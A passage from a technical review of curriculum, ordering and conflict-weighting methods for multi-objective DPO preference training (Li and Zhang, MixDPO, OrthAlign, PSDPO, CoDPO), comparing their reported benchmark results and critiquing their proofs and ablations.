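The main experiment used Llama 3 8B and about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with five random seeds. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of demanding user requests.

| Training | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.52 | 28.4% | 22.1% |
| DPO | 8.15 | 35.2% | 28.6% |
| Nine stages, pairs assigned at random | 8.08 | 34.5% | 27.8% |
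| Ordered by complexity only | 8.12 | 35.9% | 29.3% |
| Ordered by distinguishability only | 8.28 | 38.5% | 32.1% |
| Both, distinguishability first | 8.32 | 38.8% | 32.6% |
| Both, complexity first | 8.35 | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Both, sum of ranks, ties by complexity | 8.42 | 40.5% | 34.2% |
| Both, sum of ranks, ties by distinguishability | 8.48 | 41.2% | 35.1% |
| Self-paced | 8.52 | 41.8% | 35.6% |

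The random-stage run is the control that the Curry-DPO experiments lacked. It used the same number of stages and the same rule for the reference model, but didn't order the pairs by difficulty. It did slightly worse than ordinary DPO, so stages and reference updates alone don't explain the gain. Ordering by distinguishability added 4.0 points on Arena-Hard, and the best fixed path added another 2.7. The self-paced curriculum added 0.6 more, which is within the variation between seeds.

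Results were similar on the OpenAssistant dataset, where the best fixed path scored 36.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 33.2% for distinguishability alone and 30.5% for DPO. Three human annotators also compared UltraFeedback answers, preferring the two-axis model's in 51.7% of comparisons and the distinguishability-only model's in 32.3%.

Li and Zhang list a second DPO run, trained on "all pairs" in random order, that scored 33.1% on Arena-Hard, 2.1 points below ordinary DPO. They describe the dataset as having about 64,000 pairs and 64,000 prompts, or about one pair per prompt, so it is unclear which additional pairs this run could have used.

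For the noise tests, they reversed a random share of the labels and compared the best fixed path with ordinary DPO.

| Reversed labels | DPO, MT-Bench | Two-axis curriculum, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.15 | 8.48 |
| 10% | 7.92 | 8.35 |
| 20% | 7.68 | 8.18 |

The curriculum lost 0.30 points and DPO lost 0.47. Li and Zhang attribute the difference to natural noise filtering, but distinguishability is an absolute value, so reversing a label doesn't move the pair to another cell. A reversed pair with a large gap still comes early, when labels are supposed to be most reliable. It is also hard to tell which part of the method protects against noise without a noisy run of the one-axis or random-stage curriculum.

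### The gradient-variance argument

Li and Zhang support the two axes with an argument about noise in the gradient. The update from a single pair is the weight factor $w = \sigma(-\beta m)$ multiplied by the direction $g$, leaving out the constant β. For a batch of $B$ pairs, they derive the bound

$$\text{Var}[\hat G] \ge \frac{1}{B}\Big(\mathbb{E}[w]^2\,\text{Var}_{\text{PC}}[g] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g\rVert^2\big]\,\text{Var}_{\text{PD}}[w]\Big).$$

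They argue that training on simple prompts reduces the first term and training on clear pairs reduces the second, so a curriculum needs to account for both prompt simplicity and pair clarity.

The second half of this argument is weak because $w$ depends on the model's margin, not the judge's score gap. Before the first update, every weight is 1/2, so the variance is zero for both clear and close pairs. Later, a close pair whose margin has stayed near zero still has a weight near 1/2. The weights of clear pairs may vary more, since some fall towards zero as the model learns them while others don't. Close pairs would have more variable weights than clear pairs only if their margins were scattered widely around zero. For example, values of −2 and +2 for $\beta m$ give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The margins of close pairs may be scattered this way, but a small score gap doesn't imply that they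 are.

The reference updates make the second term even smaller. At a KL divergence of 0.05, the log-probability of a typical response from the model has shifted by about 0.3. With β = 0.1, most weights for pairs of such responses lie between 0.48 and 0.52. If the update rule works as written, the weights have hardly any variance for a curriculum to reduce, although the log-probabilities of responses from other models may shift more.

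The first term has a different problem, which is that $\text{Var}_{\text{PC}}[g]$ is roughly the same whatever the order of the pairs. In the proof, it is the average variance within a complexity level, and every path visits all nine cells. Sorting pairs by level does remove the variance between levels from each batch, but the proof drops that part from the bound. The proof also treats $w$ and $g$ as independent because complexity and distinguishability are nearly uncorrelated. This doesn't follow, since $w$ and $g$ both depend on the same pair and the same model. The argument may still point to something useful about early training, but it doesn't explain why one path should beat another.

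The labels can also mislead. In the proof, "high-PD" pairs have a large raw gap, which makes them the easy ones. But in the table that counts pairs per cell, the columns are difficulty ranks, so column 3 contains the closest pairs. Li and Zhang's description confirms this, because they say that complex prompts tend to have lower distinguishability and that the cells in the bottom right are slightly larger. An earlier table uses "High PD" without defining it. There too, it more likely refers to the rank, and reading it as the raw gap would reverse the result.

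### Training close pairs with a different loss

Pang and colleagues keep the closest pairs but stop comparing their responses. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, from the largest gap to the smallest. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the remaining 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs, with the loss

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t}),$$

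where $T$ is the length of the chosen response. This loss raises the probability of the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. The reason for the switch is likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses. Pang and colleagues expect this to happen most when the two are similar.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2: win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
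|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 16.77% | 9.37% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | MixDPO | 36.65% | 14.42% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 4.72% | 5.14% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral 7B | MixDPO | 6.71% | 7.67% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

Pang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but on Arena-Hard the Llama model did worse than with ordinary DPO.

An ablation compares three runs with the same first stage on the easier pairs. One then continued with DPO on the close pairs, one stopped, and one switched to supervised fine-tuning. Switching clearly raised the length-controlled win rate compared with stopping, but not the raw win rate. The large gain in raw win rate must therefore come mostly from the order of the pairs or from keeping the close ones out of DPO. Pang and colleagues also note that supervised fine-tuning counteracts DPO's tendency to make answers too long,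 which could account for much of the length-controlled gain.

The method is sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered the length-controlled win rate from 14.42% to 6.48%. At 1.5, about half of the pairs went to supervised fine-tuning, and the raw win rate fell to 2.61%, below the starting model's 10.19%. UltraFeedback's chosen responses are evidently poor examples to imitate in large numbers. In another test, Pang and colleagues used the next-closest tenth of the pairs for supervised fine-tuning instead of the closest tenth, and the length-controlled win rate fell to 8.72%. But this swap also put the closest pairs back into DPO, so it doesn't show whether they are especially useful for supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a random sample of chosen responses, with the closest pairs left out of training altogether, would test that.

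The two groups also disagree about whether a score gap predicts difficulty. Gao and colleagues found that the gaps of easy and difficult pairs overlapped so much that the gap was a poor guide to validation loss. Pang and colleagues used the same published losses and reported a clear relationship. When they based MixDPO on a reward model's gaps instead of the original ratings, the length-controlled win rate was only 7.05%. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower, so the comparison doesn't show which measure is better.

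### Order, selection or loss

The best evidence for selection comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained four models on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to difficult, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. The last two methods gave similar results, and both beat training on all pairs in random order. They conclude that the benefit comes mainly from excluding difficult pairs.

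Li and Zhang's random-stage control seems to contradict this, because the sorted curricula did much better with the same pairs. The learning rate schedule may explain both findings. Li and Zhang raise the learning rate over the first tenth of the steps and then lower it along a cosine curve. If that schedule spans the whole run and ends at zero, the last third of the steps contributes about 7% of the total step size and the last ninth only 0.3%. An easy-to-hard curriculum would then train the model almost entirely without the hardest cell, while the random-stage run would almost leave out a random ninth of the data. Running the same curriculum at a constant learning rate, or training on the easier cells in random order, would show how much order contributes.

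Studies of other kinds of training provide some evidence that order matters. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) examined pretraining. Models trained on the data from the early part of a curriculum did better than the random baseline even when that data was shuffled, and better still when it was kept in its original order. However, the comparison covered only curricula whose performance had peaked early, and the subsets ended at their best checkpoints, which favours the ordered runs. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on one user's preferences after another, and shuffling the sequence made the results uniformly worse, but the sequence consisted of whole reward models rather than pairs.

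Easy to hard may not be the best direction, either. *ReOrder-OPD* (2026) cites comparisons in reasoning training in which neither direction was always better. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) describes a suitable way to test order in mathematics, using the same data, loss and training budget for easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random order. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Li and Zhang include a hard-to-easy run. For preference pairs, the evidence is strongest for selection, the changed loss seems to help mainly with answer length, and the separate effect of order remains uncertain.

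### Difficulty with several objectives

None of these methods measures difficulty separately for each objective. Gao and colleagues compute one loss from one label, Li and Zhang use a single judge score, and Pang and colleagues use an overall rating. Prompt complexity is a second dimension of difficulty, but it has the same value for every objective. The main benchmarks in these papers don't test whether a model refuses harmful requests.

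This matters most for the objective with fewer labels. Suppose most labels in a dataset follow helpfulness, and a model trained on half of the dataset favours the more helpful response in an unseen pair, with $\beta m = 1$. The pair's validation loss is 0.31 if its label follows helpfulness, but 1.31 if its label follows harmlessness and favours the other response. In the second case, Selective DPO would probably discard the pair as too difficult, although the label is correct and the model may be able to learn it.

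MixDPO could cause a different problem. In the drain-cleaning example, the full instructions with the toxic mixture have a slightly higher average score than the refusal. If the threshold classed this pair as close, supervised fine-tuning would train the model to write the dangerous instructions, and the refusal would not enter the loss.

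## The order of objectives and of conflict pairs (2024 to 2026)

A developer who orders pairs only by difficulty assumes that they all serve one objective. With several objectives, the developer must also decide which to train first and when to introduce the conflict pairs. These decisions matter only if later training changes what the model has already learned, which in theory does not have to happen.

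### An ideal case in which order makes no difference

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, proposed training first for reward, such as helpfulness, and then for safety, with an algorithm such as DPO in each round. They showed that the best model for both can be obtained directly from the model trained for reward. The reason lies in the form of the best model. If $r$ is the reward, $g$ a safety score and λ the weight of safety, then

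$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r+\lambda g)/\beta} = \big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}\big]\cdot e^{\lambda g/\beta}.$$

The term in brackets, once rescaled, is the best model for reward alone. If a second round uses that model as the reference and trains for safety with a penalty of β/λ, it therefore reaches the joint optimum. The two exponential factors can be multiplied in either order, so training for safety first would give the same model.

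This requires each round to reach its ideal solution on every prompt, but DPO trains only on the prompts and responses in its dataset. If the data for a second round on helpfulness contains few harmful requests, the loss does almost nothing to keep the model's answers to such requests from changing.

### How much the second round undoes

Xu and colleagues trained on harmlessness pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback, in both orders. They also repeated both runs with second-round pairs from reward consistency sampling (RCS).

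| Training | Second-round pairs | Harmless rate | Win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | – | 90.38% | 35.90% | 63.14 |
| Helpfulness only | – | 38.46% | 77.23% | 57.85 |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | Unaltered | 56.53% | 72.29% | 64.41 |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | Unaltered | 75.07% | 62.36% | 68.72 |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | RCS | 84.42% | 71.13% | 77.78 |
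| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | RCS | 85.38% | 72.43% | 78.90 |

With unaltered pairs, when harmlessness was trained first, the helpfulness round undid 78% of the gain in harmlessness. In the opposite order, the harmlessness round undid 55% of the gain in helpfulness. Each model was better than the other on the objective it was trained on last. A developer who gives harmlessness more than 35% of the weight would prefer to train it second.

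A one-parameter example illustrates why the last objective has the advantage, though it is too simple to describe a real model. Suppose the parameter starts at 0, harmlessness is best at +1 and helpfulness at −1. Each round of training moves the parameter 80% of the way to the current objective's optimum. Training for harmlessness first moves it to 0.8 and then to −0.64, while the opposite order ends at +0.64. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar movement between two optima when supervised fine-tuning and DPO follow each other, with a final trade-off far from the best available. Simultaneous training would end at 0 in the example, midway between the two orders, but Xu and colleagues' simultaneous run on unaltered pairs ended almost where training for harmlessness first did.

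With RCS pairs, the two orders differ by about one percentage point on each measure, which is within sampling error. The second round undoes only 14% of the harmlessness gain when harmlessness is trained first, and 18% of the helpfulness gain when helpfulness is first. How much a model forgets therefore depends heavily on the second round's data, and order matters much less when those data also favour the first objective. Consistency may not fully explain the smaller losses, because the responses also differed, as did the learning rate in the harmlessness-first run.

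Repeating old pairs also reduces forgetting. When Xu and colleagues added the harmlessness pairs to the helpfulness round, the model reached a harmless rate of 76.53% and a win rate of 63.72%, nearly the same as when they trained for harmlessness second. Repetition therefore shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness about as much as changing the order did.

### When a later objective does no harm

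In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested whether sequential DPO always causes forgetting. They trained a Llama 3.1 model on two objectives from the same dataset, in both orders, and measured the average $\beta m$ on held-out pairs for the first objective. Here they measured $m$ relative to the original model, not the model from the previous round.

| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | $\beta m$ after round 1 | $\beta m$ after round 2 |
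|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 0.925 | 0.707 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.731 | 0.228 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 4.048 | 3.776 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 0.925 | 0.720 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 14.071 | 16.930 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.622 | 1.230 |

On HH-RLHF, helpfulness lost 69% of its margin and harmlessness only 24%, whereas harmlessness was the more fragile objective in Xu and colleagues' experiment. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the second round strengthened the first objective in both orders. Training on helpfulness first had already moved the model towards the more harmless response in 73.5% of pairs, which suggests that the two sets of labels mostly agreed. Xu and colleagues also took their harmlessness pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, but their model lost most of its harmlessness,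 so a strong harmlessness signal in the first round is evidently not enough to preserve it. The loss probably occurred because their helpfulness pairs came from a different dataset.

However, the two experiments measure different things. Bhandari and colleagues scored fixed responses and did not have the model write any. A model can keep ranking two given responses in the same order and still write a third, more harmful one.

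They also examined whether the second round's gradient directly opposes the first objective's gradient. The cosine similarity between the two was close to zero in all four settings, including those with forgetting. They conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause of forgetting and suggest indirect parameter drift instead. However, small negative values could still add up over many steps, and the average can be near zero even when individual pairs have opposing gradients. The measurement also covered only the LoRA parameters. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them.

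### OrthAlign: restricting the parameter updates

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, changed how the second round updates the model instead of changing its pairs. They attribute forgetting to updates that interfere with each other, and confine each new objective to directions that earlier training hardly used. After a first round on harmlessness, the method works as follows:

1. Take the change that LoRA made to a weight matrix and split it into separate directions by singular value decomposition. A singular value gives the strength of the change in each direction.
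2. Protect the strongest directions, which carry most of what the model learned about harmlessness.
3. Artificially strengthen some of the unused directions and check how far a reward computed on the harmlessness data falls. Choose the largest number of directions that keeps the fall within a set tolerance. By default, at least two thirds of the reward must remain.
4. Train on helpfulness with DPO, but project each update onto the chosen directions.

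The third step is needed because a direction that was harmless while unused can affect the model's answers once training strengthens it. In an ablation on HelpSteer2, raising the number of available directions from 12 to 26 lowered the harmless rate from 93.80% to 81.34%. With 14 or more directions, the win rate stayed between 63.59% and 65.79%.

Lin and colleagues also try to prove that harmlessness stays nearly constant, but their proof doesn't establish this. It assumes that the gradient of a safety score lies entirely within the protected directions, so a small update has no first-order effect on the score. It then gives an upper limit on the score's second-order change. Since a higher score means a safer model, this limits how much safety can improve, not how much it can decline. The argument would make sense for a safety loss, where lower is better.

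The measured results are stronger than the proof. The next table compares results from training on harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. The RCS figures come from Xu and colleagues, who used the same starting model and tests.

| Helpfulness and truthfulness data | Method | Harmless rate | Win rate | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 52.69% | 70.93% | 67.03% | 63.55 |
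| UltraFeedback | OrthAlign | 87.30% | 71.57% | 66.58% | 75.15 |
| UltraFeedback | RCS | 86.34% | 75.52% | 67.04% | 76.30 |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 51.92% | 72.91% | 66.50% | 63.78 |
| HelpSteer2 | OrthAlign | 91.34% | 68.83% | 67.69% | 75.95 |
| HelpSteer2 | RCS | 85.57% | 74.03% | 66.34% | 75.31 |

OrthAlign prevents most of the loss of harmlessness without requiring new responses. Its average is about the same as that of RCS, but it scores higher on harmlessness on HelpSteer2 and has a lower win rate on both datasets. Lin and colleagues left RCS out of their comparison. Their MODPO row is also unreliable, for the same reason as the MODPO row in the later MORA paper.

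The projection can be combined with other losses. With two objectives on HelpSteer2, adding the projection to MODPO raised the harmless rate from 48.46% to 79.32% and the win rate from 67.95% to 71.02%.

Lin and colleagues also reversed the order of the objectives, and the result casts doubt on their explanation. A model trained with OrthAlign on harmlessness and then helpfulness from UltraFeedback reached a harmless rate of 88.07% and a win rate of 71.12%. In the opposite order, the figures were 92.69% and 61.87%. The win rate differs by more than nine points between the two orders, nearly as much as with ordinary DPO, although Lin and colleagues call the result robust because the averages are similar.

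In that second run, the projection should have protected helpfulness. A model trained only on helpfulness had a helpfulness win rate of 77.23%, and ordinary DPO on harmlessness lowered it to 62.36%. OrthAlign lowered it just as far. Harmlessness, the objective trained last, improved from 75.07% with ordinary DPO to 92.69% with OrthAlign. Protecting earlier directions cannot easily account for this.

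Bhandari and colleagues' near-zero cosines raise a related doubt, since there is little direct opposition to remove when gradients are already almost orthogonal. The two groups define orthogonality differently, so their findings don't strictly contradict each other. But part of OrthAlign's benefit may come simply from limiting the second round's updates. Projecting those updates onto the same number of randomly chosen directions would test this.

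### PSDPO: consistent pairs first

In *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scheduled conflict pairs rather than whole objectives. Their method, Physical and Semantic DPO (PSDPO), trains a text-to-video model for both physical plausibility and agreement with the prompt. In one of their pairs, the preferred video shows a lemon sinking and bubbling more realistically, but the lemon is whole and the prompt asked for a slice.

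Meng and colleagues generated two videos for each of 10,000 captions. An automated judge chose the more physically plausible video, and a separate model scored how well each video matched its caption. The physically preferred video matched the caption less well in 51.5% of pairs. This is close to the 50% expected if the two scores were unrelated, although the paper calls it a systematic tendency. Some conflicts must also be label errors, because the judge agreed with people on only 75.5% of the pairs in a human study.

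Training lasts 3,000 steps. The first 1,000 use only consistent pairs, and the remaining 2,000 use all pairs. A conflict pair's weight falls exponentially as its caption-score gap grows. Meng and colleagues keep the conflict pairs because the pairs' physics labels can still be correct, but delay them so that the model can first form a stable preference from consistent pairs.

The table shows their ablation. VBench measures visual quality and agreement with the prompt, while VideoPhy-2 rates physical plausibility and agreement with the prompt from 1 to 5.

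| Training | VBench: prompt | VBench: quality | VideoPhy-2: prompt | VideoPhy-2: physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.65 | 85.23 | 3.073 | 3.675 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.51 | 84.25 | 3.063 | 3.743 |
| Then ordinary DPO | 77.01 | 84.23 | 3.073 | 3.755 |
| Then weighted DPO, one stage | 77.08 | 85.35 | 3.083 | 3.766 |
| Then weighted DPO, two stages | 78.25 | 85.60 | 3.130 | 3.775 |

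The two-stage version is best on all four measures. Weighting alone raised the VBench prompt score by only 0.07 points over ordinary DPO, and staging added another 1.17. But this score seems noisy or unusually sensitive to the settings. Two one-stage runs with weaker down-weighting scored 76.22 and 73.61, although both settings lie between ordinary DPO and the one-stage version in the table. Meng and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so the 1.17-point gain is weak evidence for staging.

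The claim of doubled physical plausibility refers to the hardest part of VideoPhy-2. The share of videos there that were both plausible and faithful to the prompt rose from 3.9% with the original model to 5.6% with one stage and 7.8% with two. Over the whole test, the shares were 23.4%, 25.0% and 25.8%. On scenes with interacting objects, the one-stage version did better than the two-stage version, with 27.0% compared with 25.8%.

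Even if the gain from staging is real, it may not come from the order. Without stages, conflict pairs make up 51.5% of the training examples. If the second stage samples all pairs evenly, conflict pairs make up 34% of the examples over the whole two-stage run. The schedule therefore also reduces how much the model trains on conflict pairs, as giving those pairs a lower weight would.

The theoretical argument for staging has the same limitation. Meng and colleagues set an upper limit on the drift that conflict pairs can cause in one step and multiply it by the number of steps that include such pairs. Leaving these pairs out of the first 1,000 steps lowers the total by a third, but leaving them out of the last 1,000 would lower it by the same amount. The argument therefore supports using conflict pairs in fewer steps but doesn't support delaying them.

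### Conflict as the basis of a curriculum

PSDPO appears to be one of very few published methods that order preference pairs by whether the objectives agree. Liu and Yan later adopted its weighting for language models but replaced its two stages with a correction that runs throughout training. Most curricula for DPO, including Curry-DPO and its successors, order pairs on a single quality scale and have largely not been tested with several objectives.

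A curriculum based on an average score may already put consistent pairs first, as in the drain-cleaning example. Testing whether that order helps would require three training runs on the same pairs, one with consistent pairs first, one with conflict pairs first and one with both mixed. All three would keep the learning rate constant and use each pair equally often. Meng and colleagues' ablation includes neither the reversed order nor a run on consistent pairs alone.

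## Down-weighting conflict pairs by a measured balance (November 2026)

PSDPO delays conflict pairs and gives them less weight, but Meng and colleagues had to find the strength of that weighting by trial and error. In conflict-aware DPO (CoDPO), Liu and Yan calculate this strength from the dataset before training. They use the same calculation to decide whether a dataset needs correction.

CoDPO is for datasets where the label records a preference and a separate score measures something else about each response, such as its length, correctness or safety. Liu and Yan convert this score into a cost, so a long, wrong or unsafe response has a higher cost. The cost gap $\Delta c$ is the cost of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. It is positive in a conflict pair and zero or negative in a consistent pair. Cost drift is the change in the model's average cost during training.

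### Pressure and repair

In a conflict pair the chosen response costs more, so an ordinary DPO update tends to raise the average cost. In a consistent pair it costs less, so the update tends to lower it. If $p$ is the share of conflict pairs and $\eta$ the step size, the change in average cost after one small step is roughly

$$\eta\,\big[\,p\,\kappa - (1-p)\,\mu\,\big].$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average upward pressure from a conflict pair and $\mu$ is the average repair from a consistent pair. Each is the average product of three factors: the pair's weight in the DPO gradient, the size of its cost gap, and a geometry term. The geometry term measures how far learning the pair moves the average cost of the model's answers to the pair's prompt, per unit of cost gap.

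Liu and Yan prove a lower bound on the change in cost for ordinary DPO and an upper bound for a version that gives conflict pairs smaller weights. When all weights are 1, the two bounds have the same leading terms, so the formula above must be exact for very small steps. This can be true only if the effects of one prompt's pairs on the answers to other prompts are negligible or cancel out.

The formula becomes usable before training because two of the three factors drop out. All pairs have the same gradient weight at the first step. Liu and Yan then assume that the geometry term is about the same for conflict pairs and consistent pairs. The ratio of repair to pressure reduces to

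$$\rho^* = \frac{(1-p)\,\overline{|\Delta c|}_{\text{consistent}}}{p\,\overline{\Delta c}_{\text{conflict}}},$$

which is the total cost saved across the consistent pairs divided by the total cost added across the conflict pairs. A ratio of 1 or more means that the dataset should correct itself. A lower ratio calls for a smaller weight on the conflict pairs.

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is the simplest case. Liu and Yan labelled the more detailed explanation as chosen and gave wrong answers a cost of 1 and right answers a cost of 0. The chosen answer was wrong in 71% of pairs. Every gap has size 1, so the ratio is 0.29/0.71, or about 0.4.

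In HelpSteer2, where the cost is length, 57% of the pairs are in conflict. If all gaps were the same size, the ratio would be 0.43/0.57, or 0.75. Liu and Yan report 0.71, so the average gap in the consistent pairs must be about 94% of that in the conflict pairs. Gap size has little effect on the ratio in this dataset, but it could have a large effect in others. A dataset with 60% conflict pairs would have a ratio of 1.33 if the gaps in its consistent pairs were twice as large as those in its conflict pairs.

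The ratio is below 1 exactly when the chosen responses have a higher average cost than the rejected ones, so comparing the two averages is enough to decide whether to intervene. The ratio is needed only to set the strength of the intervention.

### Turning the ratio into weights

Consistent pairs keep a weight of 1. For a conflict pair whose chosen response scores worse by $|\Delta s|$, the weight is

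$$w = \exp\!\big(-(|\Delta s|/\tau)^p\big),$$

where the exponent $p$ is a separate setting, unrelated to the share of conflict pairs. Meng and colleagues used this function with an exponent of 1 and set τ to 0.02, which halves a pair's weight at a gap of about 0.014. They wanted a weight that falls steadily as the conflict grows but never reaches zero. A very small τ amounts to hard filtering, and a very large one to ordinary DPO.

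Liu and Yan instead solve for τ. The average weight of the conflict pairs rises steadily from 0 to 1 as τ grows, so a simple search finds the τ at which it equals $\rho^*$. They set the exponent to 8, which makes the function much steeper.

| Gap, as a multiple of τ | Weight with exponent 1 | Weight with exponent 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
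| 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

With an exponent of 8, CoDPO gives mild conflicts almost full weight and severe ones almost none, so it is closer to filtering by severity than to gradual weighting. It should therefore do more than restore the balance. Suppose four conflict pairs have length gaps of 50, 100, 200 and 400 characters and the target average weight is 0.5. The search keeps the first two pairs and drops the other two, which cuts the upward pressure to about a fifth rather than a half.

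As Liu and Yan raised the exponent on HelpSteer2, the reduction in drift grew from 22% to 75%, while the model learned the preferences about equally well. So although CoDPO calculates the average weight, much of its effect depends on the exponent, which they still chose by hand.

The exponent makes no difference when the score is either right or wrong. All conflict pairs then have the same gap and get the same weight, which is 0.40 on GSM8K.

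### Shifting the margin during training

The balance changes during training because the model learns some pairs faster than others, which makes their gradient weights diverge. Liu and Yan recalculated the ratio with the current gradient weights during ordinary DPO on HelpSteer2, and it fell from 0.71 to 0.60. Conflict-pair weights that were right at the start would by then be too high.

CoDPO therefore adds a term to the loss for each pair:

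$$-w\,\log \sigma\big(\beta m + \beta\lambda\,\Delta c\big).$$

This is the same kind of offset as in MODPO, so it weakens the updates on conflict pairs and strengthens those on consistent pairs without changing their direction. The difference is that λ can grow during training. Its upper limit is the value that would cancel the initial drift if all pairs had full weight:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{2\,\overline{\Delta c}}{\beta\,\overline{\Delta c^2}}.$$

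For GSM8K, the average gap is 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42 and the average squared gap is 1, so with β = 0.1 the limit is 8.4. At that limit, the initial factor inside the gradient is 0.30 for a conflict pair and 0.70 for a consistent pair. Training begins at a tenth of the limit, where the factors are 0.48 and 0.52.

Every 500 steps, Liu and Yan estimate the average cost on the training pairs. If it has risen since the last check, they increase λ by another tenth of the limit, and they never lower it. Reaching the limit takes at least 4,500 steps, so the shift probably stays weak on a small dataset.

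### The test on six datasets

Liu and Yan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on six datasets. On each, they varied the average weight of the conflict pairs from 0 (hard filtering) to 1 (ordinary DPO). ARC consists of science exam questions, and Math-Calc is a version of GSM8K in which the chosen answer is the one with more calculations. The last column gives the average weight at which the measured drift changed from negative to positive.

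| Dataset | Label follows | Cost | Conflict pairs | Predicted balance | Observed balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness | Length | 57% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | Detail | Wrong answer | 71% | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| ARC | Reward-model score | Wrong answer | 58% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Math-Calc | Number of calculations | Wrong answer | 56% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| TL;DR | Human preference | Length | 58% | 0.59 | 0.43 |
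| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Low safety score | 2.5% | 1 or more | – |

In the first five datasets, drift rose steadily with the weight on conflict pairs. It was negative without them and positive at full weight, as the theory predicts. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the cost fell very slightly at every weight.

The ratio led to the right decision on all six datasets, but counting the conflict pairs would have done the same, because five of the datasets have more than 50% conflict pairs and the sixth has 2.5%. A dataset with a conflict rate near 50% and very unequal gaps would be a better test of the formula. PKU-SafeRLHF is also an easy case because the model hardly changed there, with its probability of preferring the chosen response rising by only two percentage points.

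The predicted strength was less accurate, with errors between 0.05 and 0.30. In four of the five datasets the prediction was too high, which leaves some upward drift. Liu and Yan attribute the errors to their first-order approximation. The moving balance could explain some of the errors, but not the one for HelpSteer2, where the observed balance was above the prediction and the ratio fell during training.

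Another possible cause is that the same change in margin affects the measured cost more for some pairs than for others. In these experiments, Liu and Yan measured cost as if the model could give only the two responses in each pair. If $q$ is the chosen response's probability under that assumption, the pair's expected cost changes by $q(1-q)\,\Delta c$ per unit increase in the margin. The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.09 when $q$ is 0.9. For the same $\Delta c$ and change in margin, a conflict pair on which the starting model is undecided therefore affects the measured cost almost three times as much as a consistent pair with $q$ at 0.9. A developer could calculate $q$ for every pair before training and check whether it differs between conflict and consistent pairs.

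### What hard filtering gives up

The same runs give the best available measurement of what a developer loses by discarding all conflict pairs. The next table shows the average probability of the chosen response, again when the model can choose only between the two responses in a pair. In the half-weight column, the average conflict weight is 0.5.

| Dataset | Starting model | No conflict pairs | Half weight | Full weight |
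|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 45.4% | 48.9% | 55.0% | 56.6% |
| GSM8K | 35.1% | 35.8% | 43.4% | 45.3% |
| ARC | 43.9% | 47.3% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Math-Calc | 42.0% | 51.6% | 62.3% | 65.2% |
| TL;DR | 51.1% | 47.9% | 56.6% | 56.7% |

Hard filtering kept only 7% of ordinary DPO's gain on GSM8K, 31% on HelpSteer2, 37% on ARC and 41% on Math-Calc. On TL;DR, the filtered model did worse than the starting model. Keeping the conflict pairs at the tested reduced weight with the least drift preserved 71% to 98% of the gain, depending on the dataset. These weights come from trying several values and measuring the drift, so the result supports partial weighting but not the formula for setting the weight.

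Part of the loss from hard filtering may come from less training, since the filter removes more than half of each dataset. But that can't explain why the TL;DR model fell below its starting point. After filtering, the chosen summary is never the longer one. A model can then fit the labels by learning that shorter is better, which makes it worse at predicting human preferences on pairs where the longer summary was preferred. Hard filtering leaves only pairs where the second criterion agrees with the label, so training on them can't separate the second criterion from the first.

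Whether the lost preference learning is useful depends on the dataset. On GSM8K, nearly every pair has one right and one wrong answer, so we can work out from the published averages how the model treats each kind of pair.

| Training on GSM8K | Probability of the chosen answer when it is right | Probability of the chosen answer when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48% | 30% |
| Hard filtering | 73% | 21% |
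| Ordinary DPO | 55% | 41% |

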